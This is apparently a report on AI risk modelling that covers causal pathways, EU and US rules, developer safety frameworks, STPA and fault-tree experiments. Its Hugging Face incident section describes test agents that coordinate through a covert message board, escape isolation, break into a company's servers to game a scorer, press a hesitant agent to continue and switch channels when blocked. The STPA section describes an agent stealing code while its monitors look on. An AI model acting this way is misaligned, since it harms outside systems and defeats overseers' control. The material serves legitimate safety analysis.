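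Some critics would drop the steps altogether. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modelling it, particularly when the experts know more about an AI system than just its benchmark scores. Experiments could test whether splitting a judgement makes it more accurate. Even if a direct estimate were equally accurate, a company could not tell from it which safeguard to buy.

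Adding detail to a scenario also reduces how much of the risk it covers. Murray and colleagues often had to narrow a scenario to estimate it, for instance by specifying the size of the target company and the attacker's budget. Their nine scenarios cover only part of cyber crime, so the total is likely to be below the full risk. Some participants in the workshop thought that many current models effectively give lower bounds for this reason. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that an AI system is safe.

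The participants largely agreed that the field should build several models instead of searching for the best one. A regulator deciding whether a risk has crossed a limit may need a broad model with cautious assumptions, while a company choosing between safeguards needs one that shows the individual steps. Comparing models with different structures can also reveal which conclusions depend on a particular way of dividing the problem. Suppose one model estimates annual fraud losses at $16 million and another at $60 million, but in both, slower bank transfers prevent more fraud than staff training does. A bank could act on that ranking without knowing which total is right.

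## How AI developers and regulators use risk pathways

The European Union now has a code of practice under which developers of the most advanced AI models trace pathways from a model to a harm. Laws in California and New York require assessments of catastrophic risk but not pathways. Few developers have published any pathways.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to those models' capabilities. One way to comply is to sign a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers these risks. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed this chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

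A company that signs must complete these tasks before it puts a model on the market:

| Task | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Identification (Measure 2.1) | List the systemic risks the model could pose and examine their nature and sources |
| Scenarios (Measure 2.2) | Develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk |
| Modelling (Measure 3.3) | Model each risk with at least state-of-the-art methods, building on the scenarios and the other information it has gathered |
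| Estimation (Measure 3.4) | Estimate the probability and severity of harm |
| Acceptance (Measure 4.1) | Decide whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin |

Every company must include four risks in its list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Code defines a systemic risk source as a factor that "might give rise to systemic risk", alone or together with others, which is close to the ISO 31000 definition of a risk source. It defines a systemic risk scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". This is looser than defining a scenario as a chain from a named source to a named consequence, because it doesn't require either to be named. The Code includes the chain in its definition of systemic risk modelling, a structured way of "specifying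 pathways" by which the model could lead to such a risk materialising.

An appendix lists 37 possible sources: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (a model's tendencies, such as making things up) and 13 "affordances and other systemic risk sources". The last group includes the number of users, the level of human oversight and weak security. An engineer would probably call the number of users exposure, and describe poor oversight and weak security as missing or faulty barriers. The list works well as a checklist of things to consider, but scoring each entry as a separate risk would count some risks more than once.

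If a scenario involves a skilled criminal group, the company's testers must be at least as good as that group at getting the model to perform. After a serious incident, the company must report the chain of events that led to it and analyse the root cause. These reports could reveal pathways that the company's risk model missed.

### What the Code leaves open

The Code does not specify a modelling method. Its glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what the companies themselves accept works best. Jackson and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. SaferAI's simulations or a Bayesian network might qualify, but a company could argue that a simpler method is enough.

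The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate", which means suitable and necessary for the purpose. It does not specify how many steps a pathway should have, or whether the analyst must account for steps that succeed or fail together.

Estimates can be in words or numbers. The Code's examples include a single rating such as "moderate", a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a pair of numerical ranges for probability and damage in euros. The numerical ranges are much more useful to a regulator. If a company rates the risk of a cyber attack as "moderate", the regulator can't tell how likely or how damaging the company thinks an attack would be. If the company instead estimates a 1 to 3 per cent chance each year of an attack costing €1 billion to €5 billion, the expected loss is €10 million to €150 million a year. That range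 is wide, but the regulator can compare it with other risks and ask how the company arrived at it.

A company might also do all this modelling and still base its decision mainly on a capability score, which measures only the source of the risk. For the four mandatory risks, it must set "risk tiers" defined by what the model can do, and it may add estimates of risk. It must consider the modelling when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give it.

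The company must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the results of its modelling, estimates each risk, and compares the risk with and without safeguards. It need not publish the full report, and must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

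| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for a model's capabilities | Required for the four mandatory risks | Required | Required |
| Pathway from the model to the harm | Required, by any state-of-the-art method | Not required | Not required |
| Estimate of probability and severity | Required, but can be in words | Not required | Not required |

The two state laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

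This definition gives an event and a consequence but not the steps between them. It also does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material". When a developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but it can choose how to carry out the assessments. For example, a developer might set a threshold of 80 per cent on a test of virology knowledge and find that its new model scores 60 per cent. It could probably satisfy either law by reporting that result, without explaining how a model that scored 80 per cent would lead to 50 deaths.

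Modeling pathways can still become a legal duty indirectly. Both laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a company that promises in its framework to model pathways must do so, which also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. New York's law lets the office that will administer it consider additional reporting requirements, which might one day include pathways (New York State Senate, 2026).

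### What twelve developers have published

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), first published in December 2025, scored the twelve companies that had done so. The researchers, at SaferAI, used 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. A score of 0 per cent meant the framework did not mention a practice, and 100 per cent meant it met the highest possible standard. One researcher scored each area, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

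The median score for risk identification was 16 per cent, and scores ranged from 7 per cent for Cohere, Naver and Microsoft to 32 per cent for OpenAI. The score measures how fully a company's published policy describes the practices the researchers were looking for, not the share of its risks that the company finds. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 47 per cent.

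Of the twelve companies scored, only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. Meta describes a scenario for each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent, and xAI lists five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon with AI. Meta scored 41 per cent for risk modelling and xAI scored 31 per cent, while the other ten scored between 4 and 29 per cent.

None of the twelve had published probability or severity scores for its risk models, though some came close:

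- Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from "low" to "very high", but it does not attach these ratings to pathways.
- NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, much like a risk priority number, but does not appear to connect the result to any scenario.
- OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

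The frameworks also cover little of the middle of the chain. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled. All twelve scored 10 per cent or less both on using red-team findings to improve their risk models and on looking for new kinds of risk.

These results are direct evidence of what AI companies put in their policies, but weaker evidence of what they do. Stelling and colleagues left out model cards and research papers, so a company with thorough but unpublished risk models would have scored badly. A company can also do less than its policy promises. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. The assessors were also not entirely independent, because SaferAI had helped develop the framework that the criteria came from and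 had contributed to the framework of G42, one of the twelve companies. They published their reasons for every score, so readers can check for bias.

Some of the scores are already out of date. Anthropic's 26 per cent for risk identification applies to the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, after the assessment had closed.

### One of Meta's pathways

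Meta's scenario for an automated attack on a large company shows how much of a causal chain a developer's framework can contain. The target is a well-protected network with up-to-date software and strong login checks. Stelling and colleagues reproduce the scenario and discuss the safeguards that Meta sets out elsewhere in its framework.

| Part of the chain | What Meta gives | Number |
|---|---|---|
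| Source | A model that can reliably solve complex hacking challenges as well as a professional | None |
| Steps | The model gets into the network, finds sensitive data and removes it, all without human help | No probability for any step |
| Consequence | A ransom demand, or the theft of the company's most important intellectual property | No amount of money |
| Safeguards | Access limited to a small number of experts for the most dangerous models, and a halt to development if safeguards are not enough | No measure of how well they work |
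| Conclusion | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, and whether safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate levels" | No definition of "moderate" |

The scenario is specific enough for testers to know which skills to measure and for security staff to know which events to prevent. But it omits who would attack, how often they would try and how much a victim would lose, so nobody could calculate an expected loss from it. It also requires every step to be automated, so a model that automated all but one step would not fit the description, though it could still make such attacks more common.

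The phrase "uniquely enable" makes the conclusion depend on what other tools can do. Suppose criminals carry out 100 such attacks a year with existing tools, and a new model would raise the number to 120. The model might pass Meta's test despite causing 20 more attacks a year, because it does not uniquely enable them.

OpenAI's framework and the 2025 version of Anthropic's also allowed each company to consider how much risk its competitors were already creating. One practical reason for this is that holding back a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But small increases can add up. If five companies in turn release models that each raise the expected harm by 10 per cent over the previous level, each can call its own contribution small, yet the expected harm rises by 61 per cent in total (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

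### Safety cases and risk models

Some developers plan to justify their decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A safety case can draw on the same pathways as a risk model, which estimates how much harm to expect.

In a safety case for the medicines chatbot, the developer might argue that the chatbot is acceptably safe because a filter removes most wrong doses and a pharmacist checks the rest, and support each part with test results. A risk model would instead estimate how often the chatbot injures patients, say 100 per million uses. That figure alone does not show whether the chatbot is safe enough to release. If the regulator allows no more than 10 injuries per million uses, the developer would have to show that its safeguards reduce the number at least tenfold. Without such a limit, developers and regulators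 can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about what "acceptably safe" means.

Safety cases for advanced AI usually rely on one or more of a few arguments, including inability and alignment. An inability argument is that the model cannot do something the scenario requires, which would break the causal chain. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt the harmful action.

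The third is a control argument, which claims that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model were capable of it. This argument depends most on a risk model because the number of attempts affects how many get past the safeguards. A filter that stops 99 per cent of harmful requests would let through one every ten years if there were 10 a year, but 10,000 a year if there were a million. The filter's test results could be the same in both cases.

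Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases cannot replace risk models, because safety cases do not aim to cover all the important scenarios or to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases. The Code of Practice similarly requires a company to report to the AI Office both the results of its risk modelling and a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

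Risk models do not settle who decides how much risk is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues propose one arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Under the Code, each company chooses and justifies its own criteria, so two companies with identical risk estimates could reach opposite decisions about releasing a model.

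## Harms that do not follow a single chain

The Code of Practice asks companies to specify the pathways from a model to a harm. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that a chain of events often describes an accident poorly. Chains usually start with a broken part or a human mistake, but accidents can also arise from interactions among parts that all work as designed.

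Suppose a hospital connects its medicines chatbot to its ordering software. The chatbot correctly states how much of a drug a patient needs per day, but the ordering software treats every figure as a single dose and orders three doses a day. The patient receives three times the right amount. Both programs meet their specifications, so an engineer who checked them separately would find nothing wrong.

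Leveson also objects that the analyst chooses where a chain starts and stops. An investigator could start this chain with the nurse who handed over the tablets, the programmer who connected the two systems, or the manager who cancelled a joint test to save money. Given the same facts, an investigator who starts with the nurse might recommend better training, while one who starts with the manager might recommend a rule against connecting untested systems.

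A fault tree can include the mismatch between the two programs, but analysts who are looking for broken parts are unlikely to think of it.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask how the people and software that direct a system could let it become dangerous, whether or not anything breaks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent works with secret code and can access the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. A weaker but trusted model checks its work, a human auditor inspects anything suspicious, and a "blue team" of developers maintains these safeguards.

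The analysis has four stages:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the losses that the people involved want to avoid, such as the theft of the company's code, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One of the 18 hazards here is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. Reversing it gives a safety constraint: the agent must not send such data.
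2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who directs what. Arrows show the commands that each controller can give and the feedback it receives. A controller can be a person, a team or a program.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks how giving it, not giving it, or giving it at the wrong time or for the wrong duration could cause a hazard.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen, and what would have to change to prevent it.

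One command in the example is the blue team's order to shut the agent down. The third stage gives four ways in which it could go wrong:

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The team does not shut the agent down when it steals data |
| What if somebody gives it wrongly? | The team shuts the agent down when no theft has occurred |
| What if it comes at the wrong time? | The team delays the shutdown after an attempted theft |
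| What if it lasts too long? | The team keeps the agent switched off after dealing with the problem |

Mylius describes a loss scenario for the delayed shutdown. The blue team detects an attempt to steal code but lets the agent continue because the company is under competitive pressure to finish an important project. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough. The security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and the decision-makers underestimate how harmful a theft would be compared with a delay. The agent keeps working and the theft succeeds.

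The detector worked in this scenario, and the off switch would have worked if anybody had used it. A conventional event tree might have a branch for "shutdown fails", but an engineer would probably estimate that branch's probability from tests of the switch. An analyst using STPA would look at the managers instead. STPA can also be used to find ordinary faults, such as a software bug in another of Mylius's scenarios that prevents the company from wiping the agent's memory between tasks.

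This STPA analysis is a demonstration by one analyst. Mylius compares the results with a sketch of a safety case that was never meant to be exhaustive, and accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Showing that STPA finds more causes would take an experiment in which teams use different methods on the same system.

The method takes a lot of work. Mylius lists at least 24 commands, which means about a hundred questions before anybody looks for causes. Mylius replies that companies can start small, and cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This evidence is indirect because the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, and the judgement about the incidents was made in hindsight.

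STPA also produces no probabilities, so a regulator cannot compare its results with a numerical limit. Analysts must still choose where the analysis stops. Mylius puts the internet outside the system's boundary and leaves out everything that happens before the company deploys the agent, including the agent's training.

### Feedback loops

Fault trees and event trees run one way, from cause to effect, but in a feedback loop the effect also changes its cause. Chin gives the example of the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. One large sell order started the fall, and automated trading programs then sold too, which pushed prices down further and prompted more selling.

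Loops can also work slowly. In an invented example, a chatbot gives a dangerous dose in one answer in 1,000. Pharmacists check every answer and catch nine errors in ten, so one answer in 10,000 harms a patient. But after each month without an accident, the hospital reduces the share of answers it checks by a tenth. After twelve quiet months, pharmacists check only 0.9¹² ≈ 28 per cent of answers, and the probability of harm has risen to

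0.001 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.28) ≈ 0.00075 per answer.

At 1,000 answers a month, the monthly chance of at least one accident has grown from about 10 per cent to 53 per cent. After an accident, the hospital would probably check everything again, and the cycle would restart. A chain drawn on the first day would put the chance of an accident at 0.0001 per answer and leave out both the later rise and the restart.

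Analysts usually handle feedback loops with a time-indexed model, such as a Bayesian network copied for each month. They must then estimate how fast people react as well as how often things fail, and few hospitals would know how quickly they relax their checks. Analysts must also choose the length of each period, and a period that is too long can hide the loop. A model of the flash crash with one step per day would miss most of the fall, because prices had largely recovered by the end of the day.

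Some loops involve too many variables to copy in this way. Jackson and colleagues think current risk models cannot handle as many variables and interactions as modeling AI risk as a whole would require.

### Harm with no initiating event

Although the flash crash took minutes, Chin notes that the shift to automated trading took years. Some researchers worry that AI could also weaken society gradually. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI catastrophes, caused by a single overwhelming event, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse.

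Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a "gradual disempowerment" that may happen without a shock. In the scenario behind Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control, AI takes over people's jobs until they cannot afford what they need to live. No single AI system causes this, and no safeguard fails on a particular day.

Even when there is a final shock, starting the analysis from it can be misleading. Suppose a hospital can cope with a breakdown of its diagnostic AI as long as 60 per cent of its doctors can still diagnose patients unaided. Each year, 8 per cent of the doctors who have this skill lose it through lack of practice. After six years, 61 per cent still have it, but after seven only 56 per cent do. The same breakdown that would have been a nuisance in the first year would now be a disaster. An analyst who assessed the risk in the first year, with the breakdown as the initiating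 event, would have rated it as low.

Propagation analysis can deal with this by following how small harms add up and spread, as PRA for AI does with its propagation operators. The hospital would track the share of doctors who can work unaided and act well before it fell to 60 per cent. It would have to measure that share for years while nothing appeared to be wrong, and choose a limit without knowing exactly where the danger begins. The forecast is also sensitive to small errors. If 5 per cent of the skilled doctors lost the skill each year instead of 8 per cent, the hospital would reach the danger point after ten years instead of seven.

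Finding such a pathway may not help an AI developer much. Chin points out that the hazard in gradual disempowerment is general capability, which is largely what people want from AI, so there is little to remove at the source. Most remedies would have to come later in the chain, through how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their jobs.

### Attackers and AI agents that change route

Unlike a mechanical fault, an attacker who is blocked on one route may try another. Suppose an attacker has three separate routes into a company, tries each in turn, and has a 0.3 probability of success on each. The probability of getting in is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66. If the company blocks one route completely, the probability falls only to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. An analyst who had modelled only the chain through the blocked route would wrongly conclude that the risk had disappeared.

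AI agents can also change route, even when nobody has told them to attack anything. According to Jackson and colleagues, the standard frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics, and do not account for AI systems that act as attackers themselves or for skills that improve quickly.

Analysts can represent such choices with an agent-based simulation. They program simulated attackers and defenders with goals and rules, let them respond to one another, and run the simulation many times. When the company closes one route, the simulated attackers move to another. But they can choose only from the moves the programmer has given them, so the simulation cannot reveal a route nobody has imagined. Its results also depend on rules that are hard to check against real behaviour. Testing real AI agents in an isolated environment avoids some of these problems, but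 it is expensive and can itself be dangerous.

Another reply is to revise the model often. Touzet and colleagues want analysts to update risk models with new evaluations, incidents and red-team results. This can be slow and costly. In SaferAI's method, a scenario takes a panel of experts up to a month of part-time work, so revising nine scenarios every three months could take up to 36 panel-months a year. New estimates are also hard to compare with old ones, because a lower figure could mean the system is safer or only that the analysts changed their assumptions. A revision made after an incident also comes too late to prevent it.

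### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, at greater length, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research also investigated. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

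The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they shared an internal service for installing software.

The table divides the incident into the parts of a causal chain. It is an illustration made with hindsight, and it does not test whether analysts could have predicted the incident.

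| Part of the chain | In the incident |
|---|---|
| Source | Models that were skilled at hacking, rarely gave up and ran with reduced safeguards |
| Initiating event | On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in the shared service |
| Pathway | Other agents found the message and began to cooperate; agents reached the internet and then gained access to Hugging Face's systems |
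| Barriers that failed or were missing | Isolation of the agents from one another and from the internet; monitoring of their reasoning, which was not running on these tests |
| Consequence | Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories |

The source of harm includes the tests as well as the models. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The agents were trying to cheat, and Wijk and colleagues found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Most already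 had answers that would have passed, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Leveson's objection also applies to the initiating event in the table. OpenAI traces similar behaviour to 8 May, when an agent in training could not open the files it needed and tried to get around its restrictions. Later that month, agents began leaving one another notes in the shared service, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. An analyst might recommend better training tasks or better rules for responding to alerts, depending on whether the chain starts in May or on 27 June.

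That decision resembles Mylius's failed shutdown, but the causes appear to differ. Mylius imagined a team that knew about the danger and gave in to commercial pressure. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the next alert, on 5 July, did not know that the message board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered, which in STPA's terms means that the feedback did not reach the controller.

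Several factors in the incident were deliberate and reasonable on their own. OpenAI wanted persistent models, had trained them to work together on some tasks, and needed to reduce safeguards to measure dangerous skills. But the agents also exploited real software flaws, so the incident is not a pure example of parts that all work as designed.

### What hundreds of agents add

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the message board in July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. These figures are approximate, and the investigators expect their analysis to contain errors. They had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident.

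A single chain usually follows one attacker through every step, but these agents could pick up where others had stopped. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each of 1,000 agents has a 0.001 probability of working out how to do any given step. If the agents are isolated, one of them must manage all three alone. The probability that at least one does so is about

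1,000 × 0.001³ = 0.000001.

If the agents share every discovery, the attack succeeds as long as each step is solved by at least one of them. The probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63 for one step and 0.63³ ≈ 0.25 for all three. Sharing makes the attack about 250,000 times as likely without making any agent more capable. Real agents share imperfectly and get in one another's way, as these did, so the effect may be much smaller, but testing one agent at a time would miss it whatever its size.

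The agents also changed one another's goals. One recognised that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real systems, and OpenAI reports that it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on. Some agents took risks that could only help the others, such as running experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. A few refused to join, and one called the attack "clearly unethical", but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in. An analyst who estimated an agent's willingness to attack from how it behaved by itself could have been badly wrong.

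The message board was also a feedback loop, because each agent that joined made it more useful to the next. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. None of this fits Chin's classification of cyber offence as an intentional, linear risk that involves a single agent. Chin had in mind people misusing AI, but nobody at OpenAI intended this attack.

The agents found a new way to communicate after OpenAI blocked the old one. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked known weaknesses in the shared service and rebuilt it, which erased the earlier messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were communicating by a different method the next day. However, OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks when the earlier message board existed. It found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication, which probably made the agents more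 likely to think of it again.

OpenAI concludes that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks "proceed linearly", and that they need several independent controls for each security objective. Some controls depend less than others on predicting the route. Blocking one channel stopped the agents for only about a day. Giving them a safe way to abandon an impossible task would remove a motive for looking for any channel, and software that reads their written reasoning could raise an alarm whichever route they took. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

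## Whether explicit chains help people find hazards

Analysts can estimate or block a pathway only if somebody has thought of it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) say the central limitation of current risk analysis for advanced AI is that it cannot list the possible catastrophes. They think the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem, makes this limitation worse. They propose generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically.

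Writing out a source, a pathway and a consequence is one systematic way to look for hazards. It might remind people of hazards they would otherwise forget, but it might also keep their attention on whatever the form has a box for.

### What a decisive test would involve

A decisive experiment would randomly assign assessors to use either a chain template or a free-form prompt, such as "list everything that could go wrong". All of them would assess the same AI system with the same documents and amount of time. Judges who did not know which form each assessor had used would then compare the answers with an independently compiled list of hazards.

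A template usually includes extra questions and worked examples besides the chain, and any of these could help. A third group could answer the template's questions in random order, with no links between them. If this group did as well as the template group, the template's benefit would come from the questions rather than the chain. The judges would also need a way to score valid hazards missing from the independent list, or assessors would get no credit for their most original ideas.

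Such a test would need a fair number of people. Suppose the list has 20 hazards, free-form assessors find 8 on average, template users find 10, and the standard deviation within each group is 3. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (3 / 2)² ≈ 35 people.

With only seven people per group, the experiment would reliably detect only a difference of about 4.5 hazards.

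The average number of hazards found per person can also mislead, because companies usually assess risks in teams. Suppose each of ten free-form assessors has a 30 per cent chance of finding any given hazard, independently of the others. Together they would find about 97 per cent of the hazards (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If a template leads all ten to the same half of the list, each person finds more, but the team finds only 50 per cent. Real teams would fall between these extremes, so the researchers should count the hazards found by each group as well as by each person.

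None of the experiments below compares a chain with a free-form prompt. Each tests something narrower, and most come from outside AI.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports a study of how the layout of a fault tree affects people's estimates, also described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). College students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 such failures each branch caused.

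One group of students saw a tree with six main branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the main branches probably did not cover all possibilities. Students who noticed the gap should therefore have counted the missing causes under "all other problems".

| Share of failures due to | Full tree (93 students) | No starting, ignition or mischief branch (29 students) | No battery, fuel or engine branch (26 students) |
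|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other problems" if students had allowed for the gap | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 per cent of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students who saw a tree without these branches attributed only about 6 percentage points more to "all other problems" and assigned most of the rest to the branches that remained. They blamed the battery for 43 per cent of failures, compared with 26 per cent among those who saw the full tree, although the shorter tree contained no new information about batteries.

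The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The mechanics assigned 6.0 per cent to "all other problems" with the full tree and 21.5 per cent with the shortened one, when the second figure should have been 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same tree moved only 16 per cent. But both groups of mechanics were small, and even they failed to account for more than half of the missing share.

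In a further study, people who saw an incomplete tree also gave lower estimates of the overall chance that a car would fail to start. An incomplete diagram can therefore make a whole system look safer than it is.

A later experiment, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect:

- **Availability.** People judge a cause to be common if examples come to mind easily, and a missing branch brings none to mind.
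- **Ambiguity.** Some causes could belong to several branches. A loose cable, for instance, might count as a battery problem when there is no branch for the starting system.
- **Credibility.** People may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

The experiment found that availability broadly threatens estimates of likelihood. Ambiguity made the problem worse where the tree's designers could not remove it, but credibility explained none of the effect. This suggests that warning assessors not to trust a diagram would help little, because the missing causes still would not come to mind.

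Availability can also distort a list written on a blank page. Slovic and colleagues report that students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judged homicide to be a more common cause of death than diabetes, which killed about twice as many people. Two newspapers had printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People on flood plains tended to treat the largest recent flood as the worst that could happen. Someone who lists AI hazards from memory may likewise start with those in the news.

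The car experiment isolates the effect of leaving out branches, because the groups otherwise had the same task. Every participant had a tree, so the experiment cannot show whether using one helps. Participants also did not have to think of new hazards, and the main branches were parts of a car rather than steps in a pathway. Still, the experiment is indirect evidence of a danger in ready-made templates. If a company's form has headings for the four risks that the European Code of Practice requires, plus a box for "other", assessors may well put too little in that box. Asking them for their own list before they see the form is an easy precaution.

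Experts also miss hazards because they fail to ask certain questions. Slovic and colleagues cite the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Another example is a levee that only partly protects a flood plain. People feel safe and build more houses behind it, so floods become rarer but the average yearly damage can increase. An analyst who drew the levee only as a barrier would miss this. Asking how people will react to the safeguard might reveal it, but an analyst could ask that without drawing a chain.

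### Comparing one technique with another

Some researchers have compared the structured methods that safety engineers use to find hazards. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) comes closest to a decisive test. It compared fault trees and FMEA, which both follow chains of events, with STPA, which looks for unsafe control.

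The researchers randomly assigned 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart, all with some experience of software in embedded systems, to three groups of seven. The students analysed a train's door controls, a car's anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft system that warns pilots of a possible collision. They had design documents, step-by-step guidelines and paper templates.

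The researchers counted how many different software safety requirements the students found with each technique. A safety requirement, like a safety constraint in STPA, restates a hazard as a rule for preventing it, such as a rule that the software must keep the doors shut while the train is moving. The researchers also recorded how long the students took and asked how easy each technique was to understand and use.

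| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Different safety requirements found | More with STPA than with fault trees or FMEA |
| Time taken | Longer with STPA, for people with little or no experience of it |
| Ease of use, ease of understanding, applicability to software | No statistically significant differences |

The researchers predicted that STPA would find more requirements and be more efficient, but only the first prediction held. The extra time STPA took makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a student finds 12 requirements in three hours with STPA and 8 in two hours with a fault tree. Both rates are four an hour, so the student might have reached 12 with the fault tree in another hour. Still, the result suggests that a chain of failures is not the best structure for finding problems in software, which can cause harm without anything breaking.

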